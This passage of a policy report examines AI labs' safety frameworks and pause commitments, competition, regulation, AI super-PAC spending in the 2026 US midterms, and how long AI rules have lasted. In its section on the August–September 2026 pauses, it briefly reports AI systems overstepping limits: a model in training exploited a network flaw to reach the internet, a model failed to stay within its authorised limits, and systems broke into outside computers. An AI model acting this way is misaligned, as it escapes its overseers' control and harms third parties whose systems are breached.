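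Competition seems to be the most important reason. Unclear tests did not require Anthropic to drop the promise, since it had already dealt with them in May 2025 by adopting stronger safeguards as a precaution. If the next safeguards were impossible to build, the 2023 policy called for Anthropic to stop. Stopping looks unreasonable mainly if one expects other companies to continue.

TheZvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any lab worthless. In the company's defence, the first version of the policy allowed the board to amend it after consulting an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But this also means the promise was never stronger than the board's willingness to keep it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this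 appropriate, as any company can.

The new version of Anthropic's own rules is stricter about disclosure. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. The rules changed in much the same way as California's safety bill did between SB 1047 and SB 53, with fewer limits on what a developer may do and more requirements to explain what it does.

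### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its own safety policy in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons or hacking. For "Critical" capability, it requires them during development too. A section on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must meet three conditions:

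1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The public acknowledgement does constrain OpenAI, because outsiders could see that it had used the clause. The other two conditions are weaker than they look. The more dangerous a rival's release makes the world, the easier it is to argue that another risky model adds little danger. The minimum level of protection also depends on the rival. If a careless company weakened its safeguards twice, OpenAI could weaken its own each time and still be the more careful of the two.

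Competitors can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its safety advisers assess whether safeguards are sufficient, they consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, and the three conditions do not apply to that assessment.

Google DeepMind had used similar wording two months earlier, writing in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

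| Policy | Effect of a careless rival | Duty to pause or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | None, except in an extreme emergency | Whenever safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May affect whether it adopts the measures | Depends on whether others act too |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust safeguards, on three conditions | No release at High, and no unprotected development at Critical, without sufficient safeguards |
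| Anthropic, May 2025 | May lower safeguards | Pause training if security is inadequate |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removes most duties to delay | Only with a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors are careful |

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 also lets the state penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so it can change its voluntary policy without necessarily changing what California can enforce.

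### The pauses of August and September 2026

Despite these clauses, several companies stopped work after the summer's security incidents while their rivals continued. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing OpenAI needed. If that applied to everything it did, a rival with the same hardware and no monitoring could do about 20% more work.

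On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety requirements slow releases.

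Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

These decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition makes any unilateral pause impossible, but weaker evidence that a company would stop for long. The known pauses lasted days or weeks, much less than the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated American models had over Chinese ones. OpenAI had also begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so when it shelved the model's successor, it gave up an upgrade rather than its main product.

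The companies also had selfish reasons to stop. Their systems had already broken into other organisations' computers, and another breach could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. A danger that falls mainly on outsiders, such as AI help with a biological weapon, might not create the same pressure before anyone was hurt. Still, the pauses were costly, and no government had ordered them. Companies may find it easier to pause after a specific failure than to honour a general promise made years earlier.

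### Why companies disagree about regulation

A company might be expected to oppose any law that raises its costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why it might not. If a rule raises competitors' costs more than its own, the competitors may charge more or sell less, which lets the company raise its price. If its sales stay the same, its profit changes by

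sales × (rise in price − rise in its own cost per unit)

Suppose an AI company sells 10 million subscriptions, and a safety rule adds $1 to the monthly cost of each. The rule adds $4 per subscription for its rivals, and their higher costs let the company raise its monthly price by $2. The company gains $10 million a month. If competition limits the price increase to 50 cents, it loses $5 million a month instead. The theory therefore implies that some large companies can gain from regulation, but not that they always do.

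A fixed cost can have a similar effect. A $10 million audit is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 1.7% for one that earns $600 million. A company also gains an advantage when a law requires what it already does, because its competitors then have to pay for the same work. Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, which required large developers to publish one.

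Companies that release their models' weights, such as Meta, have different interests, because rules about misuse and shutdown are harder for them to follow. An investor such as Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many start-ups, some of which build on open models. It may lose money from a rule that a large company in its portfolio could easily afford to follow.

| Company | Supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
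| OpenAI | Federal licensing, May 2023; federal override of state AI laws, March 2025; Illinois's audit law, 2026; mandatory national rules, September 2026 | SB 1047, August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Amended SB 1047, with reservations, August 2024; SB 53, September 2025; Illinois's audit law, 2026 | Parts of SB 1047, July 2024; ten-year moratorium on state laws, June 2025 |
| Google | Federal override of state laws on frontier models, March 2025; EU code of practice, with reservations, July 2025 | SB 1047, 2024 |
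| Meta | Fewer barriers for open models, August 2026 | SB 1047, 2024; EU code of practice, July 2025 |
| xAI and Elon Musk | SB 1047, August 2024; safety chapter of the EU code, July 2025 | Colorado's 2024 act, by lawsuit, April 2026 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 | SB 1047, 2024 |

OpenAI changed position most often. Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but the company opposed California's bill a year later and asked the White House for relief from state laws in 2025. By 2026 it supported Illinois's audit law, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national rules. These positions are more consistent than they appear, since OpenAI has usually preferred federal rules to state ones. Its support for the Illinois law was a real change, though OpenAI may have had less to lose by then because similar state laws were spreading.

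Musk's record is harder to explain by business interest alone. He signed the 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause the same month he founded xAI. He supported SB 1047 although it would have covered his company, but in May 2026 he reportedly helped persuade President Trump not to sign an order on voluntary testing. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have been more consistent, and their positions mostly fit their interest in open models and start-ups.

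Anthropic's position on regulation became stricter over time. It asked for changes to SB 1047 before giving it cautious support, then backed later state laws more clearly. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called transparency legislation "the right place to start", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A month later the company gave up its promise to pause. A company that thinks only a rule binding everyone will work can consistently weaken its own rule while asking for laws, though doing so can look hypocritical.

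### Offers to slow down together

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for others, but the other two proposals depended on competitors and governments. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees, likewise favoured slowing down if others did the same. Employees can't commit their employers to a pause, but their support can make one easier for executives who fear losing staff.

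Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Nobody announced a date, a limit on training or a list of companies that would have to join.

A conditional offer to pause has an advantage over a promise to pause alone, because it never requires a company to stop while its competitors continue. In the earlier payoff tables, each side could prefer restraint once it trusted the other to hold back. But a company risks nothing by making an offer with vague conditions, since it can always say they have not been met. A credible offer would have to specify what work stops, at what level of capability, who must join and who decides when to resume.

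A company's offer to slow down if its competitors do is less likely to take effect the more competitors it requires. Suppose a company will slow down only if five competitors do, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing. The chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 80% each, it falls to 33%. The company could improve these odds by requiring agreement only from competitors close enough to overtake it during the slowdown. It would then have to decide whether those include Chinese developers.

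Companies also need a way to check on each other. Evaluators inside a company could see whether a large training run had stopped, which outsiders usually can't. These evaluators would help only if they had access to the relevant computers and could report a violation without the company's permission.

Finally, a company that breaks the agreement has to face consequences. Anthropic's experience shows that a board can easily amend a voluntary policy. A company could put its pledge in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, so that the state could penalise a violation. But the law's penalties are trivial for a large developer, and a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A contract with large penalties would be stronger, as would a statute that prohibited everyone from proceeding.

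### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to delay their products may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreements to limit output are among the most suspect. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

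Such agreements can harm or help the public, as two disputes over car emissions show. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2019 it investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emission standards than the Trump administration wanted. It closed the investigation without charges, but a company considering a safety agreement might still worry that a hostile administration would investigate it.

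The antitrust risk depends on what companies agree to do. Each company may pause on its own, even after seeing a competitor pause. Companies may also share safety research or write technical standards together, although courts can still examine whether the cooperation harms competition. Jointly deciding when to release new models would be much riskier. Companies might be able to coordinate under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also exempt a specific safety agreement from antitrust law.

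Companies are freer to lobby together for a law. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the lobbyists want to hurt a competitor. A statute would solve the antitrust problem and bind companies that had refused to join the slowdown. Established companies would also have a chance to influence its terms.

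### Do safety rules protect established companies?

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI executives who ask for regulation are like the bootleggers of Prohibition, because licensing would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He borrowed the comparison from the economist Bruce Yandle, who noted that Prohibition pleased both the Baptists who opposed alcohol and the bootleggers who sold it illegally. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering.

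Quartz read Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI risk as partly a "positioning statement". Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the suggestion that Amodei was protecting his market position and thought he felt a genuine obligation to warn people. Whether an executive is sincere or cynical reveals little about whether a rule they support would help their company or meet a public need.

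The strongest reply to Andreessen is that the main duties in SB 53 and Illinois's law apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei made this point about SB 53 when he answered Sacks, and added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have to buy audits and a new start-up doesn't, so the revenue threshold, if anything, gives small competitors an advantage.

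The objection is stronger against licensing, which can stop a newcomer from selling anything until officials approve it. It also applies to rules that open-model developers can't follow at a reasonable cost, and to thresholds that legislators later lower. A company just above $500 million would find an audit harder to afford than OpenAI would, though such a company isn't small.

So the accusation fits Altman's 2023 licensing proposal better than the laws that Anthropic and OpenAI have since supported. Legislators can reduce the danger further by funding some of the testing with public money and letting companies choose among independent auditors.

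## Voters, campaign money and the 2026 US elections

People at rival AI companies also funded opposing sides in the November 2026 US elections. Polls had shown for years that most voters wanted stricter AI rules, but before 2026 hardly any seem to have chosen a candidate for that reason.

### Why broad support did so little

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned, more excited, or equally both. In the summer of 2023, 52% of 11,201 adults were more concerned, and in June 2025, 50% of 5,023 were. Questions about rules produced larger majorities. In July 2023 YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, and 72% wanted to slow AI development while 8% wanted to speed it up. In spring 2025, 80% of 3,128 adults told Gallup that the government should keep rules for AI safety and data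 security even if that slowed development.

Polls in autumn 2026 found similar views. In a September Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

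People can want rules for AI without disliking it. An October survey in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of respondents viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably.

Opinion on AI rules therefore changed much less in these three years than the rules' political prospects did. Salience, the weight an issue has when people decide how to vote, changed more. In September 2024 Pew asked registered voters how important each of ten issues was to their vote, and AI was not on the list. Two years later it was one of 16, and 44% called it very important to their vote, which put it eleventh, behind the economy at 84% (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

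A small example shows why salience matters to a legislator. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a district, and 800 of them favour an AI rule. If 1% of supporters and 10% of opponents would change their vote over it, a legislator who backs the rule gains 8 votes and loses 20. If 5% of supporters would change their vote, the legislator gains 40 and still loses 20, although support for the rule is still 80%.

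In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper found that business usually gets its way while the public ignores a subject, but loses much of that advantage once voters start to care.

### A wider coalition with different demands

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models, did the most to make AI an important issue to voters, because people could see them and blamed them for higher electricity bills. Democrats used the issue in the state elections of November 2025. In Georgia, Peter Hubbard attacked "sweetheart deals" for data centres and won a seat on the state's utility commission by 26 points, according to The Blaze's *Big Tech’s AI boom hits voters hard*. The conservative commentary warned Republicans that they were on the wrong side of the issue. Fortune (2025)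 noted that no exit poll had yet measured how much the issue affected votes.

By August 2026, 65% of Americans and 52% of Republicans opposed building data centres in their community, according to a survey of 1,000 adults described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the AI industry, so opposition to a data centre is weak evidence of support for safety audits.

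More people worry about AI taking jobs than about it causing a catastrophe. In an October poll reported by The Pulse of NH (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*), 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Unions had already acted on the concern about jobs. The Teamsters backed California bills that would have required human drivers in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

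Concern about child safety led parents and social conservatives to support restrictions on AI. In September 2025, parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides testified to a Senate subcommittee, and the next month Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The same month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

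These groups want different rules, and some of their demands conflict.

| Group | Rules it tends to want | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Residents near data centres | Construction bans, local approval, protection from higher bills | Building unions want the construction jobs |
| Other unions | Limits on replacing workers and on automated management | Employers in many industries object, not just AI companies |
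| Child-safety groups | Age checks, limits on companion chatbots, a right to sue | Privacy groups object to age checks |
| Populist and religious conservatives | Child protection, state authority, limits on superintelligence | Many dislike anti-discrimination duties like those in Colorado's 2024 act |
| AI safety groups | Audits, incident reports, power to stop a dangerous release | Few voters ask for these specifically |

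Like the opponents of the 2025 moratorium, these groups can more easily block a law together than agree on one.

### What the AI industry copied from crypto

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Cryptocurrency companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, financed a super PAC called Fairshake for the 2024 elections. Its method had three parts:

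1. Raise a very large fund early and publicise it.
2. Spend heavily against one or two prominent critics. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and its network spent about $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio.
3. Support likely winners in both parties, so that the next Congress contains friends whoever controls it.

The method relies on deterrence. A $100 million fund could spend $10 million against only ten of the 535 members of Congress, but no member knows who the ten will be. A legislator without strong views on crypto has little reason to risk opposing the industry. The advertisements don't have to mention the industry's cause, and those against Porter didn't mention crypto.

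In 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, that the industry wanted, and 18 Democratic senators voted for it. Fairshake's spending probably helped, although the new president also supported the bill.

The method works best when the public is indifferent, because candidates then lose nothing by accepting the industry's help. Few voters had strong views on stablecoins, but many had come to dislike AI data centres.

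### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC, launched in August 2025. It supports light federal rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor.

Public First followed a few months later to campaign for stronger safeguards. It is led by two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections. The donation may still help campaigns by freeing other money for them.

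The totals below come from NDTV Profit, which reported them soon after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
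| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Stan cites a tracker that counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs, well below the $117 million total of these figures. The tracker covered House and Senate races, but the groups also spent money elsewhere, including over $2 million by Leading the Future on the Florida governor's race. That doesn't explain the whole gap, and Public First's own figure may include costs that the tracker left out.

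Leading the Future's win rate of 85% looks much better, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without its help, and the other eight each had a 50% chance. Even if the group changed no results, about 43 of its candidates (40 × 0.97 + 8 × 0.5) would be expected to win, a rate of 89%. The split is hypothetical, but it shows that a rate of 85% is no evidence of influence. A fair measure would compare each group's wins with the number expected without its help.

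Backing safe candidates can still make sense if a donor wants access. They will be in Congress to take the donor's calls, and one friendly committee member may be enough to weaken a bill. But this support does not always stop candidates from favouring AI rules. NDTV Profit reports that Byron Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules after Leading the Future helped him in Florida, and that Ben McAdams of Utah, another major beneficiary, called for "federal guardrails".

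### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future singled out Alex Bores to punish. He had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which is 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

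Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, even though super PACs spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, such as having worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler. The result is therefore weaker evidence of the industry's power than is often claimed. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, so the seat went to another supporter of AI rules.

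The $8 million campaign against a man who wrote an AI law could still have deterred state legislators elsewhere. But they would also notice that his supporters spent $15 million to defend him, whereas Fairshake had no comparable rival in 2024.

The primary also hurt Leading the Future's own fundraising. Brockman had given $25 million earlier in the year but withdrew a planned second donation of the same size after OpenAI employees strongly objected, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

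AI super PACs then mostly avoided close races. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The main exception was South Carolina, where allies of Leading the Future made a late attempt to save Republican Senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

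Reports differ on how much the industry spent there. NDTV Profit gives "more than $4.1 million", while Stan gives $4.8 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) also gives $4.8 million and traces it to two arms of Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future. The figures don't contradict each other, and the lower one may rest on earlier filings or omit some of one arm's spending. The higher figure is probably better because one of its sources identifies who paid.

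### The November results

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They also took six governorships from Republicans, which gave them 30, and gained full control of six more state governments, according to Lau and colleagues. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 act, both won House seats.

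Data centres featured in several of the largest upsets. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on building them and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat from Jon Husted, whom Brown's advertisements called the "face of data centers in Ohio". A crypto super PAC spent $55 million against Brown, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser*. The crypto industry had invented this method of campaign spending and had helped defeat Brown once before.

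By the most common count, voters also approved 40 of the 41 local restrictions on their ballots. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, written for the advocacy group More Perfect Union, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count 44 approvals out of 47, though some results were still incomplete. Across the measures they examined, 77% of 265,967 votes favoured restrictions. In Ohio, 11 municipalities passed outright bans and seven others approved milder limits.

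These margins are large, but the votes took place where residents were already worried enough to put a measure on the ballot. The total is also only about 0.2% of the number who voted in the 2022 midterms. Many of the measures were temporary or conditional. The Week's *Data centers* quotes a *Washington Post* editorial that interpreted the results as a demand for "better terms" rather than a rejection of data centres.

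### How much of the result AI explains

The NBC exit poll is the main evidence that AI affected the national result. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in the poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

A voter can call many issues crucial, however. In a separate poll for the Associated Press, more than half of voters called government corruption crucial, according to HeadTopics' *AP Voter Poll Links Trump Policies and Inflation to Republican Midterm Losses*. The results are very different when people must choose a single issue. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken just before the election, in which registered voters named their top issue. Cost of living, democratic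 norms and immigration together took 87%, leaving about 13% for everything else.

| Survey | What respondents said | AI or data centres | Top-rated issue in that survey | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 1,765 adults | Single top issue | At most about 13% | Cost of living, 48% | *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* |
| Gallup, 1,057 registered voters | "Extremely important" | Data-centre construction, 30% | Economy and health care, 50% each | EconoTimes |
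| AP-NORC, 1,119 adults | Among the most important issues | AI, 35% | Economy, 85% | EconoTimes |
| Pew, registered voters | "Very important" | AI, 44% | Economy, 84% | Hartig |
| NBC exit poll | "Crucial" or "major" factor | Data centres, 56% | Not comparable | Nazzaro and Frazin |

The share of voters who cared about AI ranges from at most 13% to 56%, depending largely on the question asked. These answers can all be true, because many people counted data centres among their reasons for a vote but few counted them as the main one.

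Even a strong reason may not change how people vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that Republicans who opposed data centres still mostly voted Republican. But survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the issue may have moved some voters, but people who had turned against Trump for other reasons may also have turned against an industry he championed.

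It is also unclear whether voters preferred Democrats on AI as a whole. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it. On data centres, however, Democrats led by 21 points among battleground voters in an exit poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026).

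General anger at the president could have produced a Democratic victory even without AI as an issue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 48% of those voting said their vote was against Trump, and 25% said it was for him. Inflation and the war with Iran were both unpopular.

AI may have mattered more in some districts. Jeff Van Drew, a Republican who had supported a large data centre in his New Jersey district, won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by three in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*. But Republicans lost ground almost everywhere, so the data centre may not explain his defeat. A better test would compare the swing in districts with disputed data centres to the swing in otherwise similar districts without them. Until someone does that, the most reasonable estimate is that data centres helped Democrats in some close races but did not cause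 the national wave.

If members of Congress believe that supporting the AI industry cost their colleagues seats, that belief will affect their votes even if it is partly wrong. Fairshake gained influence in much the same way after Brown's defeat in 2024. Before the 2026 election, an internal memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and predicted that politicians would avoid the next one if he lost, which he did. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the party's message about beating China had failed to win over voters.

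### What the new majority can do

Investigations are the easiest step for Democrats in the new Congress. Committees can demand documents and testimony without the president's approval or 60 Senate votes. Lau and colleagues report that the planned subjects include chip exports, federal surveillance and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. Hearings could keep public attention on AI between elections and supply the evidence for a bill.

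Democrats have not agreed on who should lead work on AI in Congress. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, declined to rule out a special House panel on AI. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his post as Democratic leader on 1 December by defeating Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports such a committee.

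The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus gives members a way to work across committees and parties. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, who co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act. The caucus plans to help write and advance bills, but as a voluntary group it can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the House floor. It may be most useful for finding Republican votes for a safety bill. Such a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to pass, as Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the election.

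President Trump could also veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take about 31 Republican votes in the House alone. Opponents of new federal rules therefore kept their strongest means of blocking them despite losing the election. But states with new Democratic governments can pass their own rules without Republican votes in Washington.

AI laws will also have to compete with other issues for Congress's time. About four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority, compared with eight in ten for lowering the cost of living, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. Limits on data centres fit both priorities if voters think they will hold down electricity bills, but audits and release rules for frontier models do not address living costs. A legislator could therefore respond to the election by restricting data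 centres without regulating the models.

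## Which rules have lasted, and why

Elections change who has the power to weaken an AI rule, but some rules lost force without any change of government. The table lists 13 rules adopted since October 2022 and shows how long each went without being weakened. The count starts when officials signed or released the rule or, for EU law, when it entered into force. It ends when a weakening was announced or took legal effect. If neither has happened, the count runs to 1 December 2026.

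| Rule | Legal form | Adopted | Days to first weakening | Who weakened it | Method | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on AI chips for China | Agency regulation | 7 October 2022 | 1,158 | President Trump | Allowed H200 sales to approved buyers | Licences, now also for rented computing |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Voluntary | September 2023 | About 600 at most | Anthropic | Exception for careless rivals, then removal | Duty to delay in two situations |
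| Order 14110 | Executive order | 30 October 2023 | 448 | President Trump | Revocation | Testing office; 10^26 threshold in other laws |
| Colorado AI Act | State statute | 17 May 2024 | 468 | Legislature and governor | Delay, then replacement | Notice, explanation and human review |
| AI Act, first bans | EU statute | 1 August 2024 | None in 852 | | | All, with a further ban from December 2026 |
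| AI Act, general-purpose models | EU statute | 1 August 2024 | None in 852 | | | All, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | EU statute | 1 August 2024 | 725 | Parliament and Council | Delay and an exemption for machinery | Most duties, from December 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Statute | December 2024 | Under 400 | Government | Grace period for investigations and fines | Duties, for now without fines |
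| AI diffusion rule | Agency regulation | 13 January 2025 | 120 | Commerce Department | Announced it would not enforce the rule | Nothing |
| Take It Down Act | US statute | 19 May 2025 | None in 561 | | | All |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | 29 September 2025 | None in 428 | | | All |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | 19 December 2025 | 98 at most | Governor and legislature | Amendment agreed before signing | Disclosure and incident reports, from January 2027 |
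| Illinois's SB 315 | State statute | 6 July 2026 | None in 148 | | | All, with main duties from 2028 |

### How much 13 cases can show

Thirteen rows is a small sample, and three of them come from one statute. The sample also includes some of the best-known AI rules, and a rule can become well known because people fight over it. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. Many of those may have kept their force without attracting attention.

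The table leaves out what happened before adoption. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, before Governor Newsom signed it. The law looks like a success in the table because nobody has weakened it since. Its opponents may have left it alone because the parts they disliked most were already gone.

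Several of the laws are too new to judge. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, and New York's amended law and Colorado's replacement law both start in January 2027. Even SB 53 is only 428 days old. Colorado's 2024 act was also intact at that age, but 40 days later the legislature delayed it. SB 53 is in a stronger position, though, because its duties took effect in January 2026, while those in Colorado's act never did.

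President Trump's administration weakened all three measures it inherited from President Biden. But in Colorado, New York and the EU, the same institutions that adopted the rules later weakened them, and Anthropic weakened its own rule too. Supporters who prepare only for a hostile successor may therefore overlook the risk that the institution that adopted a rule will weaken it.

### What happened to older laws

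Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the US domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised their findings in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4 to 5% chance of changing substantially or ending, and about a 1% chance of ending. At that rate, 34% to 40% of programmes would change substantially or end within the decade. Programmes that survive the decade are much safer afterwards.

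AI rules have weakened much faster than the yearly risk of 4 to 5% for federal programmes would predict. The 13 rules in the table were on the books for a combined 19 years or so, counting each rule until it was first weakened or until December 2026. At that risk, about one would have weakened, but eight did. Part of the gap arises because the table favours contested rules and counts a postponement as a weakening. Another reason is that federal programmes usually pay people, who will complain if the money stops.

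Research on repeals also suggests that laws are most at risk in their first ten years. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* draws on his book with Nate Birkhead, for which they classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. Repeals were less likely to pass than any other kind of bill. They succeeded most often when the majority party had few internal factions and had just won power after a long time without it. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that legislators repeal laws to fix defects, whatever they say in public.

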